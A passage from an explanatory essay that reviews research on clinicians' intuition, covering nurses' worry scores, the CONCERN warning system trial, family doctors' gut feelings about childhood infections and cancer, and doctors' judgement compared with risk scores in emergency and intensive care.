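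### Confidence, neighbouring tasks and years on the job

The strength of an intuition is a poor guide to its accuracy, as the studies of mental health clinicians' confidence showed. According to Kahneman and Klein, this is because confidence often depends on how well the available information fits together, regardless of its quality. Several pieces of weak evidence make a convincing story when they all support the same conclusion. Mistaken intuitions also come to mind as quickly and easily as skilled ones, so people can't tell them apart by how they feel.

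Kahneman had encountered this problem as a young psychologist in the Israeli army in the 1950s. After watching candidates for officer training in field tests and interviewing them, he felt sure he could tell how well each would do. Results from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he remained just as confident about each new candidate. He called this the illusion of validity.

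Kahneman and Klein believe that even experts are poor at judging the reliability of their own hunches. Experts are better at noticing that a case is unusual. A doctor, for example, may see that a patient's symptoms fit no familiar disease and start a deliberate search for the diagnosis. Kahneman and Klein think this is a real skill because the doctor is comparing the patient with known patterns.

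Experts can also carry confidence from a task they have mastered to one they have not. Kahneman and Klein call this uneven skill "fractionated expertise" and believe it is the rule. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both of Shanteau's lists because they did well at some of their tasks and badly at others. Auditors can be good at checking money owed to a company and much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail. A financial analyst may understand a company's business well and still be unable to tell whether its shares are cheap. An expert's good record at one of these tasks is therefore weak evidence of skill at another.

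Years of experience do not guarantee skill either. Early studies that Larrick and Feiler cite found practising clinical psychologists no better at diagnosis than psychology students. People's performance tends to level off when their work stops challenging them, so a doctor who has seen thousands of routine cases may learn little from the next thousand. Militello was surprised to find few differences between nurses who had worked in neonatal intensive care for an average of ten years and those who had worked there for two. Militello suggests that two years may be enough to learn to assess the bowel disease, but this is a guess, because the less experienced group had only five nurses and the study did not measure their accuracy.

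Experience can change how a person makes good judgements even when it doesn't simply make them more accurate. Kulatunga-Moruzi, Brooks and Norman (2004) gave doctors photographs of skin conditions, written lists of the signs visible in them, or the list followed by the photograph. Trainee doctors made more accurate diagnoses when they read the list before seeing the photograph. Family doctors and dermatologists were less accurate when they used the list, whether or not a photograph followed. The list, which included irrelevant signs, seems to have disrupted their own routine for finding the important ones. A hospital that makes everyone work through the same checklist may therefore help its beginners but make its best diagnosticians less accurate.

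### Counting nurses' worry

Many hospitals have a rapid response team that comes to the bedside when a patient on an ordinary ward is getting worse. Most of the criteria for calling it are thresholds for vital signs such as heart rate and blood pressure, but some hospitals let a nurse call the team just because the nurse is worried. *Nurses' worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients* (Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues, 2015) reviews 18 studies to identify what prompts this worry. It lists 37 signs and symptoms, from noisy breathing and cold feet to a change in the patient's behaviour, and finds that worry can arise before vital signs change.

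Of the 13 studies that drew on qualitative accounts, 11 described nurses who knew something was wrong but couldn't say why. None of the five studies that analysed worry calls to a response team recorded this. Nurses may find a reason by the time they call, or feel that they must give one. Either way, call records probably miss some of their gut feelings. When Douw and colleagues published their review, it was still unclear whether letting nurses call for help because they were worried improved patients' outcomes.

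Researchers at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota tested nurses' worry about patients by having the nurses record it before they knew what would happen (Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues, 2019, *The fifth vital sign?*). Nurses on four wards scored each patient from 0 to 4 at the start of a shift and updated the score whenever their view changed. They returned 93% of the expected forms, covering 31,159 patient-shifts (one patient during one nurse's shift).

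The nurses identified 492 possible deteriorations. Three reviewers who did not know the worry scores examined each case, and a majority confirmed 380 (77%). Nurses with less than a year of experience were right 68% of the time, compared with 79% for the others. This is some evidence that experience helps early in a career, but it does not show whether nurses keep improving after the first year.

A patient normally had a 0.15% chance per day of needing a transfer to intensive care. With a worry score of 3 or 4, the chance was 2.6% (likelihood ratio 17.8), and with a score of 4 alone it was 5.8% (likelihood ratio 40.4). Even at the highest level of worry, about 16 in 17 patients did not go to intensive care within a day, though many of them had been getting worse but recovered on the ward.

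The reviewers examined only cases that nurses had flagged, so the 77% measures how often an alarm was right, not how many deteriorations the nurses missed. Romero-Brufau and colleagues could count the transfers to intensive care that nurses failed to predict, and the worry score's AUC for transfers was at least 0.92. But nurses called a doctor or other provider in at least 93% of the cases in which worry rose to 2 or more. Those calls could lead to transfers, so some predictions may have come true because the nurse acted on them, a milder version of the typhoid physician's problem. The team also compared the nurses' AUC with those of warning scores in other published studies, not with a score for the same patients, so it remains unclear how much worry adds to predictions based on vital signs.

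The background section of *How nurses use National Early Warning Score and Individual Early Warning Score* cites a Danish study by Fuhrmann and colleagues in which one in five patients on general wards developed abnormal vital signs. These patients were three times as likely as others to die within 30 days, and in half of the cases the nurses did not know that the vital signs were abnormal. Even if nurses are usually right when they worry, they can therefore still miss many of the patients who need help.

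### From nurses' charting to a warning score

Worry scores give nurses another form to fill in. A team led by Sarah Rossetti at Columbia University instead looked for signs of worry in the records nurses already keep. Their system, CONCERN (Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses), relies on worried nurses checking patients more often and at unusual times, and writing more about them. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain* (Rossetti, Knaplund and colleagues, 2021) explains how the model turns these habits into a prediction. The model uses the fact that a nurse measured a patient's heart rate at three in the morning, but not the heart rate itself. It also counts comments attached to measurements, extra doses of as-needed medicines, scheduled medicines the nurse withheld, and topics in nursing notes, including expressions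 of general concern.

The researchers chose some of these features because they knew how nurses work. For example, a comment next to a normal oxygen reading often means the nurse has had to keep increasing the patient's oxygen to maintain that reading. A model that used only the reading would treat the patient as stable.

Rossetti and colleagues compared CONCERN with MEWS and NEWS, two widely used warning scores that add up points for abnormal vital signs. They put all three into one statistical model to predict death, cardiac arrest, sepsis, a rapid response call or an unexpected transfer to intensive care. After adjusting for the other two scores, the rate of these events was 6.7 times as high among patients with a high CONCERN score as among those with a low one. The corresponding figures for MEWS and NEWS were 1.7 and 1.6. This direct test clearly showed that nurses' behaviour contains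 signal that the vital-sign scores lack. The size of the advantage is less certain, because the researchers reduced each score to low, medium and high, and because worried nurses help trigger some of the events, such as response calls.

The often-repeated claim that CONCERN gives 42 hours' more warning means that a high CONCERN score predicted events 48 hours later about as well as a high MEWS or NEWS score predicted events six hours later. It does not mean that the alarm went off 42 hours earlier for each patient.

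Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2021) published the trial's protocol as *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*. They planned to randomise 86 units at four hospitals in two health systems. Beside each patient's name, nurses and doctors on the intervention units would see a green icon for low risk, yellow for increased risk or red for active deterioration. The designers set the thresholds so that 2–3% of patients would be red and 20–25% yellow. Staff could click on the icon to see the reasons for a score. Staff on the other units would not see the scores. The researchers randomised whole units because staff who move between patients would otherwise carry information between the groups.

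The trial, published in April 2025, included 74 units and 60,893 hospital stays, about half of them on units with CONCERN. NEJM Journal Watch gives the death rates as 0.55% with the system and 0.95% without it, which is one fewer death for every 250 patients, or about 120 fewer across some 30,000 stays. The raw rates imply a 42% reduction, but *AI tool captures all-cause deteriorations, lowers risk of death by 35%*, in Becker's Hospital Review, gives the trial's estimate as 35.6%. The gap between the two figures probably reflects the protocol's planned adjustments for patients and units. Stays were 11.2% shorter with CONCERN, and the risk of sepsis was 7.5% lower.

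Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* reports that patients on CONCERN units were also about 25% more likely to move to intensive care. The protocol had listed unexpected transfers to intensive care among the bad outcomes that the system should reduce. Since deaths fell, the most likely explanation is that doctors moved some patients in time to save them. In UCSF CODEX's *Q&A with Kelly Gleason, PhD, RN, FAAN, on the CONCERN study*, Gleason, a nurse researcher at Johns Hopkins who admires the trial, still asks whether every rescue was necessary.

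The trial is strong evidence that showing staff this score saves lives, but weaker evidence that the benefit depended on nurses' intuition, because the control units had usual care rather than a different score displayed in the same way. Some of the benefit may have come from showing any reasonable warning to doctors who rarely read nursing notes.

### When a gut feeling becomes an input

In CONCERN, as in Wittman's scale for schizophrenia patients, clinicians observe and a formula combines their observations. Unlike Wittman's scale, CONCERN doesn't require nurses to rate anything or explain themselves. Their actions give the model information that only they have, even if they could not put it into words.

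This changes what a nurse's opinion adds to the score. Before the model existed, a worried nurse and a high vital-sign score were two partly separate pieces of evidence. But a CONCERN score may be red because the same nurse has been checking the patient all night. If the nurse takes it as independent confirmation, they count their own worry twice, which is the correlation neglect that Amin and colleagues describe. A doctor who hears from the nurse and then sees the red icon can make the same mistake. The score could also sustain itself if a red icon leads nurses to check a patient more often and the extra checks keep the icon red.

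The model also depends on nurses noticing and recording things. Nurses make no extra checks on a patient whose decline nobody has noticed, so hospitals still have good reason to use vital-sign scores alongside CONCERN. Gleason points out that charting habits differ between hospitals, units and individual nurses, and that nurses on a hectic shift may enter measurements late. Delays are most likely when patients are very ill, which is when the warning matters most. Nurses who know how the score works might also chart more to get a doctor's attention. Gleason does not see this as a flaw, since it would give nurses an effective way to show concern, but the same amount of charting would no longer mean what it did when the researchers built the model.

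Updating the model is also difficult because using it changes the outcomes it would learn from. If a red score prompts a transfer to intensive care, the record shows a correct prediction, but if it prompts treatment that prevents a cardiac arrest, the record shows a false alarm. The trial's protocol included a silent mode, which reduces this problem because the software calculates every score but shows it to nobody. Data from these periods are unaffected by the scores but still affected by the nurses, who continue to call doctors when they are worried.

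## Family doctors' gut feelings about sick children and cancer

Family doctors have less information than nurses on a hospital ward. They see a patient for a few minutes, often before an illness has produced its characteristic signs, and most test results arrive too late to help them decide. Serious illness is also rare among their patients. Van den Bruel and Thompson (2014), in *Research into practice*, estimate that fewer than 1% of children who visit a family doctor with an infection have a serious one, such as pneumonia or meningitis. At the first visit, doctors miss up to half of the children with meningococcal disease, one of the deadliest of these infections. Many doctors report that they sometimes sense something is wrong with a patient without knowing why. Researchers, nearly all in Europe, have measured how often these feelings are right.

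### Two infections out of six

*Clinicians' gut feeling about serious infections in children* (Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues, 2012) reports on 3,890 children who saw a family doctor or community paediatrician in Flanders, Belgium, in 2004. At the end of each consultation, before any test results or referral, the doctor recorded whether the illness seemed serious from the child's history and examination, which the researchers called the clinical impression. The doctor also recorded whether they had a gut feeling that something was wrong, even without being sure why. An answer of "unsure" counted as a yes.

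Children counted as having a serious infection if they spent at least 24 hours in hospital with a confirmed infection from a fixed list. A panel that did not know the doctors' answers decided which children met this definition. Twenty-one did, and 12 of them had pneumonia.

The doctors judged 3,369 of the children not to be seriously ill. Six of these had a serious infection.

| Children judged not seriously ill | Serious infection | No serious infection | Share with serious infection |
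|---|---|---|---|
| Gut feeling | 2 | 44 | 4.3% |
| No gut feeling | 4 | 3,319 | 0.12% |

The doctors had a gut feeling about two of the six infected children (33%) and 44 of the 3,363 others (1.3%), which gives a likelihood ratio of 25.5. The risk of a serious infection was 0.18% among all the children and 4.3% among those the doctors had a gut feeling about, so about 22 out of 23 children in the second group had no serious infection. The absence of a gut feeling gave little reassurance, because the doctors had none about four of the six infected children.

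These figures are very uncertain because they rest on only six infections. The 95% confidence interval for the likelihood ratio runs from 7.9 to 82.0, which puts the risk after a gut feeling between 1.4% and 12.8%. If the doctors had sensed one more of the six infections, the ratio would have been 38, and if they had sensed one fewer, 13. The study is still good evidence that the gut feelings carried some information, because 46 gut feelings assigned at random to these children would have caught two or more of the six infections only about 0.3% of the time.

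Acting on the feeling would have meant 22 false alarms for every infection caught. Whether that is too many depends on what the doctor does next. Van den Bruel and colleagues recommend that inexperienced doctors do a full examination, seek advice from a more experienced colleague and tell parents clearly when to come back, rather than send all these children to hospital. These steps require few resources.

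Doctors did not always act on their gut feelings. At the first visit, they did not refer nine of the 21 children with serious infections, although they had a gut feeling about four of those nine. They attributed three of these four cases to a viral illness and the other to an asthma attack, but three of the four children had pneumonia.

### What set off the feeling

The researchers also looked for what prompted a gut feeling about a child who did not seem seriously ill. They measured each prompt with an odds ratio, the odds of a gut feeling when the prompt is present divided by the odds when it is absent, with the other recorded features held equal. A history of convulsions had an odds ratio of 62, but with a wide confidence interval of 4 to 1,070. Parents' concern that this illness was different from earlier ones had an odds ratio of 36, with an interval of 12 to 107. Rapid breathing, weight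 loss, reduced consciousness and a child who would not laugh also made a gut feeling more likely.

Parents' concern looks like a good source of information the doctor lacks, since parents have seen all of a child's earlier illnesses. But the researchers had told the doctors that a gut feeling might come from a mother who seemed unusually anxious, so the instructions may have produced some of the link between parents' concern and doctors' gut feelings. Parents' concern is also less informative in a hospital. *Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling* (Urbane, Gaidule-Logina and colleagues, 2019) studied 162 feverish children at an emergency department in Riga, Latvia. About two thirds of the parents thought the illness was different from earlier ones, and their concern had a likelihood ratio of only 1.4.

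The Flemish doctors' gut feelings also failed to reflect some warning signs. The doctors were no more likely to have a gut feeling when a child had a high temperature, although about one in 20 children who see a family doctor with a temperature of 40°C or more has a serious infection. The doctors were much less likely to have one when a child had diarrhoea, even though it can be an early sign of sepsis. Van den Bruel and colleagues suspect that doctors may misunderstand this symptom.

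### Why experience did not help

In Flanders, senior doctors' gut feelings were no more accurate than junior doctors'. They should have been more accurate if doctors learn their intuition from experience. The odds of a doctor having a gut feeling that went against their clinical impression fell by 5% for each year since graduation.

Van den Bruel and colleagues suggest that doctors gradually learn what triggers their gut feelings and begin to consider it consciously when they assess patients. If so, experience would improve their clinical impression and leave only the most puzzling cases to gut feeling, so comparing gut feelings alone would miss the improvement.

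Another possible explanation is that family doctors lack the quick, clear feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for skilled intuition. At the rate seen in Flanders, a doctor who judges ten sick children a week to be not seriously ill will be wrong roughly once a year, and may never find out if the parents go straight to a hospital. Vaccination has also made serious infections rarer, so doctors have less experience of them than they used to, as Van den Bruel says in the University of Oxford's summary of the study. The feedback theory would predict a lack of improvement under these conditions. But the result may be due to chance, because 21 infections are too few to compare doctors by seniority with any precision.

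Doctors might improve more if they learn the diagnosis sooner. In Riga, where hospital tests soon showed who had a bacterial infection, the likelihood ratio was 4.9 for qualified paediatricians' gut feelings and 2.4 for trainees', but the confidence intervals overlap widely. In a Dutch study of cancer by Donker and colleagues, when doctors with more than 15 years' experience referred patients on a gut feeling, 43% of those patients had cancer, compared with 26% for less experienced doctors. Gut feelings in that study were also more often right about older patients, so the gap may be partly due to differences between the doctors' patients.

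### A feeling as the first question in a decision tree

Van den Bruel and others had already used the Flemish data in 2007 to build a decision tree with gut feeling as its first step. It asks four questions:

1. Does the doctor feel that something is wrong?
2. Is the child short of breath?
3. Is the child's temperature above 39.95°C?
4. Does the child have diarrhoea and is he or she between 1 and 2½ years old?

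A single yes marks the child as at risk. The last two questions cover signs that the doctors had neglected in forming their gut feelings. In the original data, the tree had a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 87%.

Verbakel, Lemiengre and colleagues (2015), in *Validating a decision tree for serious infection*, tested the tree on new patients in Flanders in 2013 and 2014. In general practice, 11 of 3,147 episodes of illness were serious infections. The tree flagged all 11, including four doctors had not identified at the first visit. It flagged 23% of all the children, or 17% with the temperature threshold rounded to 40°C. Even with the rounded threshold, 98% of the flagged children had no serious infection. The tree is therefore mainly useful for identifying children who can safely stay at home.

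The tree's safety is less certain than its sensitivity of 100% suggests. A tree that misses one infection in five would still catch all 11 in about 9% of studies this size. None of the 11 children had sepsis or meningitis, so the study could not show whether the tree finds these infections in general practice. It found only 70% of the sepsis and meningitis cases in emergency departments. Verbakel and colleagues concluded that the tree could not rule out serious infections in hospital settings. Adjusting its thresholds raised the sensitivity in outpatient clinics to 92%, but more than half of the children without a serious infection then tested positive.

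The doctors in the validation study also had gut feelings much more often than those in 2004. *Should all acutely ill children in primary care be tested* (Verbakel, Lemiengre and colleagues, 2016) reports concern about roughly 11% of the same general practice patients, compared with 3% in the earlier study. Since the feeling alone picked out more than 80% of the 11 infections, its likelihood ratio must have been about 8 to 10. A ratio that high is still strong evidence for a single sign, but it is less than half the 2004 figure of 22 for all children.

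The 2016 study was a trial of a finger-prick blood test for C-reactive protein (CRP), which rises with inflammation. Some practices tested every child, and others tested only the children the tree flagged. The second group tested 80% fewer children, and all four children with serious infections in that group were among those tested. A CRP level below 5 mg/L ruled out serious infection in both groups, but this result is also imprecise because there were only 11 infections in total.

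In *A clinical decision tool including a decision tree, point-of-care testing of CRP*, Verbakel, Burvenich and colleagues (2025) reported a larger trial that randomised 171 Belgian practices with 6,750 children. Doctors in the intervention group used a version of the tree without the diarrhoea question, gave a CRP test to the children it flagged, and handed parents a booklet of warning signs. They prescribed antibiotics to 16% of the children at the first visit, compared with 22% under usual care. Recovery took no longer, and no child died in either group. The trial did not test the tree without gut feeling, so we cannot tell how much of the benefit came from the doctors' intuition. It does show that an unexplained feeling can be safe and useful when it leads to a three-minute test instead of directly to a prescription.

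In this decision tree, a doctor's gut feeling can trigger a positive result but cannot reverse one, so a breathless child still gets a positive result even if the doctor feels sure the child is fine. Doctors in the 2025 trial could override the tool, but they had to record why.

### When the signs are already on the form

The Flemish study showed that gut feeling added information beyond a doctor's yes-or-no impression of the child, but it did not test whether the feeling would add to a model that had the child's individual signs. Turnbull, Lucas and colleagues (2018), in *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling*, came closer to that test with 8,394 English children with a cough and a respiratory infection. Doctors and nurse practitioners filled in a form about each child's symptoms and examination, then answered yes or no to the statement that their gut feeling was "something is wrong".

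The clinicians said yes for 20% of the children. Of these, 1.8% went into hospital with a respiratory infection within 30 days, compared with 0.7% of the others. The odds ratio was 2.5, but it fell to 1.1 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.89) after adjustment for other predictors of admission. Adjusting for just two signs, wheezing and skin that pulled inwards around the ribs with each breath, was enough to remove the clear association. The clinicians' gut feelings seem mostly to have reflected what they had just written down. In Riga, too, the doctors had noted at least one recognised warning sign in 21 of the 23 infected children about whom they had a gut feeling.

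The two large studies conflict less than they appear to. A clinician who has just recorded crackles in a child's chest may well say that something is wrong. Among the English children, 53% of those who prompted a gut feeling had crackles, compared with 10% of the others. The Flemish study defined the feeling more narrowly and analysed it separately among children who seemed well. Turnbull and colleagues tried to replicate this in children who prompted a gut feeling but had a low severity score. The odds ratio was 1.3, with an interval from 0.4 to 4.1, which is too wide to show whether the feeling was predictive in this group. The outcomes also differed, since many of the English admissions were for wheezing or croup, not for the infections on the Flemish list.

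Antibiotics could have hidden some of the predictive value of gut feelings. The English clinicians prescribed them to 82% of the children they had a gut feeling about and 26% of the others. If the drugs kept some children out of hospital, correct feelings about those children would have been counted as false alarms. Turnbull and colleagues doubt this, because other studies of such infections found that antibiotics did not reduce admissions. If they are right, clinicians gave many children antibiotics because of a feeling that added little to what they had already recorded.

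### Suspecting cancer

Cancer poses a similar problem for family doctors, because its early symptoms, such as tiredness and weight loss, have many harmless causes. In *Understanding the role of GPs’ gut feelings in diagnosing cancer*, Friedemann Smith, Drew and colleagues (2020) reviewed 12 articles and pooled four studies that counted later diagnoses. The odds of cancer were 4.2 times as high when the doctor had recorded a gut feeling (confidence interval 2.3 to 7.9).

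The four studies differed greatly. Hjertholm and colleagues studied ordinary consultations in Denmark, Scheel and colleagues did the same in Norway, and Holtedahl and colleagues followed patients with abdominal symptoms in six countries. Ingeman and colleagues studied Danish patients whom a doctor had already referred for urgent tests. The counts in the review give these results:

| Study | Patients with a gut feeling | Cancer after a gut feeling | Cancer without one | Likelihood ratio |
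|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hjertholm | 6% | 3.1% | 0.5% | 4.8 |
| Holtedahl | 18% | 5.8% | 1.3% | 2.9 |
| Scheel | 28% | 3.8% | 0.6% | 2.6 |
| Ingeman | 23% | 24.0% | 14.1% | 1.6 |

The third column shows the positive predictive value, the share of gut feelings that turned out to be right. Ingeman's doctors were right most often, but their patients already had a high risk, and the feeling raised it least. The Dutch study by Donker and colleagues found a still higher predictive value of 35%, but without the base rate, that figure is little help in judging how much the feeling raised the risk.

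The likelihood ratio was highest in the study where doctors reported the feeling least often, and the studies of children follow the same pattern. The ratio was 22 when Flemish doctors had a gut feeling for 3% of all children, and about 2 when English clinicians had one for 20%. A doctor who reports only strong feelings will have fewer false alarms but miss more cases. Much of the disagreement about how good gut feelings are may therefore come from differences in how strong a feeling had to be before doctors recorded it.

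Wording also matters. According to Friedemann Smith and colleagues, the outlying study, Ingeman's, asked about "gut feeling", while the others used terms such as "suspicion". A doctor can suspect bowel cancer for an explicit reason, such as blood in the stool, and a study that counts this as intuition measures textbook knowledge as if it were gut feeling.

Oliva-Fanlo, March and colleagues (2022), in *Prospective Observational Study on the Prevalence and Diagnostic Value*, tried to solve this problem with a standard 11-item questionnaire. After seeing 1,487 patients with a new complaint, 155 Spanish family doctors felt alarmed about 22% of them and reassured about 75%. Within two months, 12% of the patients who had caused alarm had a new diagnosis of cancer or another serious disease, compared with 2.5% of those who had caused reassurance. Alarm was 2.8 times as common for patients who received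 such a diagnosis as for those who did not (a likelihood ratio of 2.8).

By six months the predictive value had risen to 18%, because more patients in both groups had fallen ill or received a diagnosis, which raised the base rate. The likelihood ratio had fallen to 2.4, so the doctors' alarm had not become more informative. Only nine patients had cancer, too few to show how well alarm predicts it. The association remained after an adjustment for age, sex and whether the patient had any symptom from a list of cancer signs. But 60% of patients had at least one of these symptoms, and the adjustment treated a cough the same as a breast lump, so it removed only part of the information a doctor could have got from an ordinary symptom checklist.

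The most recent meta-analysis, *Gut feeling for the diagnosis of cancer in general practice* (Yao, Kaneko and colleagues, 2023), found that gut feelings had a sensitivity of 40% and a specificity of 85%, which gives a likelihood ratio of 2.7. An earlier version, *Gut instinct for the diagnosis of cancer in general practice*, had put the sensitivity at 11% and the specificity at 99%, a ratio of about 11. No study in either version met all the usual quality criteria. Even a sign as weak as the newer figures suggest can be worth acting on in England, because the threshold for urgent investigation is only a 3% risk of cancer. With those figures, a gut feeling raises a patient's risk to 3% if just over 1% of the patients with symptoms have cancer.

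In Denmark and parts of Britain, doctors can cite a gut feeling as a reason to refer patients with vague symptoms to dedicated clinics. Of the 4,823 patients referred to Oxfordshire's clinic between 2017 and 2023, 8.8% had cancer (The Independent) and 10.9% had another serious disease (University of Oxford, 2025). *Risk of cancer and serious disease in Danish patients with urgent referral* reports cancer in 20.2% of 6,698 patients. These rates are well above 3%, but they cover everyone the clinics saw, including patients with abnormal blood tests or marked weight loss, so they do not measure the accuracy of gut feeling.

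### Who gets tested and what gets written down

Gut feelings can also seem more accurate than they are because doctors are more likely to investigate patients they suspect of having cancer. The Norwegian doctors in Scheel's study investigated 89.5% of these patients and 30.6% of the others. If their suspicions were worthless and cancer came to light only through these investigations, they would still have found it 2.9 times as often in the patients they suspected. The actual figure was about six times, so unequal testing cannot explain the whole difference, but it may have inflated it. Follow-up was also unequal in Spain, where 52% of the patients who caused alarm went on to see a specialist, compared with 32% of those who caused reassurance.

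The same bias could affect the Flemish results. Doctors referred children more often when they had a gut feeling, and a hospital X-ray can reveal a mild pneumonia that would have cleared up at home. Van den Bruel and colleagues point out that the feeling was about as diagnostic among children who seemed well, whom doctors had less reason to refer. But this comparison is based on the same six infections. A study could avoid this bias by giving every patient the same tests, which is hard to justify when fewer than 1% are seriously ill.

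All the Flemish, English and Spanish doctors reported their feelings before they knew the outcome, so hindsight could not have improved their record. But they reported them at the end of the consultation, after questioning and usually examining the patient, so we can't tell whether a feeling was a first impression or a conclusion based on the examination. Taking part in a study may also have made doctors more suspicious than usual, which Oliva-Fanlo and colleagues think partly explains the high rate of alarm they found.

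Many gut feelings go unrecorded in everyday practice. Friedemann Smith, Kristensen and colleagues (2021), in *GPs’ use of gut feelings when assessing cancer risk*, note that gut feeling is generally not considered a legitimate reason for a cancer referral. Doctors in the earlier review said that specialists had rejected such referrals, and some doctors had learned to leave the feeling out of their letters. They also described noticing changes in a familiar patient's colour, posture or way of speaking. Researchers build cancer risk models from coded records, which rarely include such details, so the models cannot learn from them.

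A British report cited in the review suggested that doctors could use these models to "legitimise" urgent referrals based on a gut feeling. This would work only when the feeling comes from symptoms and risk factors that the model includes. A doctor who is worried because a patient has turned an odd colour would get no support from the score.

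## Emergency and intensive-care doctors against risk scores

Emergency and intensive-care doctors see much sicker patients than family doctors, and they often learn within hours or days whether they were right. They also have many risk scores available, so researchers can compare a doctor's overall impression with a score for the same patient. Doctors have matched or beaten the scores in many of these comparisons, which makes hospital medicine the best case for expert judgement over statistical prediction.

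### Clots in the lung

A pulmonary embolism is a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lung. It can kill, but its main symptoms, chest pain and breathlessness, have many other causes. Before ordering a scan, doctors estimate how likely a clot is, either with a points score or from their overall impression of the patient, which medical researchers call gestalt.

In 2013, Penaloza and colleagues compared doctors' impressions with risk scores in 1,038 French and Belgian patients from an earlier study. Emergency doctors, some still in training, had recorded each patient's clinical details and rated the risk of a clot as low, moderate or high (NEJM Clinician, 2013). The researchers later used those details to calculate two standard scores, the Wells score and the revised Geneva score. About 31% of the patients had a clot. The doctors' impressions had an AUC of 0.81 (confidence interval 0.78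 to 0.84), compared with 0.71 for the Wells score and 0.66 for the revised Geneva score.

The doctors were better than the scores at identifying both low-risk and high-risk patients. They rated 43% of the patients as low risk, and 7.6% of these had a clot, whereas the Geneva score rated only 26% as low risk, and 13% of these had one. That is about 446 patients for the doctors and 270 for the score, with roughly 35 clots in each group, so the doctors rated many more people as low risk without missing more clots. They also rated 24% of the patients as high risk, and 72% of these had a clot, whereas the Wells score rated only 7% as high risk, and 58% of these had one.

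The Wells score includes some clinical judgement. According to *Which Is More Valuable in the Diagnosis of Pulmonary Thromboembolism*, it includes the doctor's opinion about how likely other diagnoses are, while the revised Geneva score uses only objective facts. The revised Geneva score did worst. This would be expected if the doctors' opinions contained useful information, but other differences between the two scores could also explain it.

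*When Do Clinical Decision Rules Improve Patient Care* (2013), an editorial about the study, concluded that skilled clinicians should probably abandon both scores. NEJM Clinician drew the milder conclusion that a doctor's gut feeling is probably as accurate as a score. The milder conclusion is safer because the researchers calculated the scores afterwards from the records, where a missing or mistaken entry would make a score less accurate without affecting the doctor's judgment. Inexperienced doctors may also still need a score, since *Diagnosis of Pulmonary Embolism*, a review of the evidence, reports that the accuracy of overall impressions tends to rise with experience and is uncertain for beginners.

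### Sepsis in the first 15 minutes

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and doctors often have to start treating it before test results arrive. In *Early Physician Gestalt Versus Usual Screening Tools for the Prediction of Sepsis* (2024), by Knack and colleagues, 59 senior emergency doctors marked critically ill patients' chance of sepsis on a scale from 0 to 100, first 15 minutes after the patient arrived and again at 60 minutes. The study excluded patients with injuries, transfers from other hospitals and patients whose diagnosis was obvious. Of the remaining 2,484 encounters, 275 (11%) ended with a discharge diagnosis of sepsis.

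| Prediction at 15 minutes | AUC |
|---|---|
| Doctor's impression | 0.90 |
| Regression model fitted to the recorded data | 0.84 |
| Four standard scores (qSOFA, SIRS, SOFA, MEWS) | 0.66 to 0.67 |

Data from the rest of the first hour made little difference to these results.

Most of the doctors' lead over the standard scores came from the weakness of those scores. The regression model, using only recorded data, closed about three quarters of the gap. The remaining quarter, an AUC difference of 0.06, is the most that could come from things the doctors noticed but nobody recorded.

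Even that difference may come partly from how the researchers defined sepsis. An emergency doctor who suspects sepsis treats the patient for it and writes the suspicion in the record. The colleagues who later choose the discharge diagnosis can read that record, so the doctor's first impression may have influenced the outcome it was supposed to predict.

### Who will die in intensive care

Sinuff, Adhikari and colleagues (2006), in *Mortality predictions in the intensive care unit*, reviewed 12 studies in which doctors and scoring systems predicted, during a patient's first 24 hours in intensive care, whether the patient would die. In pooled results from seven of the studies, the doctors had an AUC of 0.85 and the scoring systems 0.63.

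The doctors' lead over the scores was smaller across the full set of studies. Sinuff and colleagues also compared the two methods by diagnostic odds ratio, which is the likelihood ratio of a prediction of death divided by the likelihood ratio of a prediction of survival. In the seven studies, this ratio was 12.4 for the doctors and 2.3 for the scores, more than a fivefold difference. Across all 12 studies, the doctors' ratio was only 1.9 times the scores' (confidence interval 1.2 to 3.1). Sinuff and colleagues considered both methods only moderately accurate and of limited use for decisions on the first day.

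A high AUC can also come from easy pairs, in which one patient was plainly dying and the other plainly recovering. *A prospective study of consecutive emergency medical admissions* describes one of the 12 studies, in which clinicians did better than the scores for patients at either extreme of risk but worse for those in between. Doctors are most likely to want a second opinion about the patients in between.

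A more serious problem is that intensive-care doctors can make their own predictions come true. Rocker, Cook and colleagues (2004), in *Clinician predictions of intensive care unit mortality*, followed patients on ventilators at 15 hospitals. When doctors put a patient's chance of surviving intensive care below 10%, they were more likely to later withdraw ventilation, dialysis and drugs that support blood pressure. These low estimates predicted death better than illness severity or organ failure did, and their link with death was strongest in patients whose organs were failing least. The doctors may have seen something that the measurements missed, but withdrawing treatment would produce the same pattern.

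Suppose that 30 of 100 patients would die even with full treatment, and a doctor labels 20 of the 100 hopeless at random. If the doctor withdraws life support from those 20 and they all die, 24 of the other 80 will also die. The doctor's predictions then have an AUC of 0.73, even though they were random guesses. Real doctors do not choose at random, and they do not withdraw treatment from everyone they expect to die. Still, a score that nobody acts on is at a disadvantage when compared with a doctor whose predictions affect treatment.

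The accuracy of the doctors' probabilities therefore matters, and an AUC does not measure it. If a doctor doubled every estimate, the patients would stay in the same order and the AUC would not change. In *PREMIUMS*, Depauw, Bogaert and colleagues (2022) asked doctors and nurses at a Belgian university hospital to predict the risk of death for patients in their care. The average prediction for death in intensive care was 15.1%, but only 8.5% of the patients died there. A family that heard the higher figure might agree to stop treatment too early.

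Doctors do not always predict better than risk scores. In *Predicting hospital mortality*, Patrício, Marques and colleagues (2012) found an AUC of 0.84 for a standard severity score, 0.77 for consultants and 0.67 for junior doctors. The study had only 72 patients, so the difference between the score and the consultants could easily be due to chance. *Comparing In-Hospital Mortality Prediction by Senior Emergency Resident's Judgment and Prognostic Models* found that an organ failure score predicted deaths in hospital significantly better than senior trainees in emergency medicine did. A shortened version of the score did about as well as the trainees.

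### How rarely researchers ask the doctor

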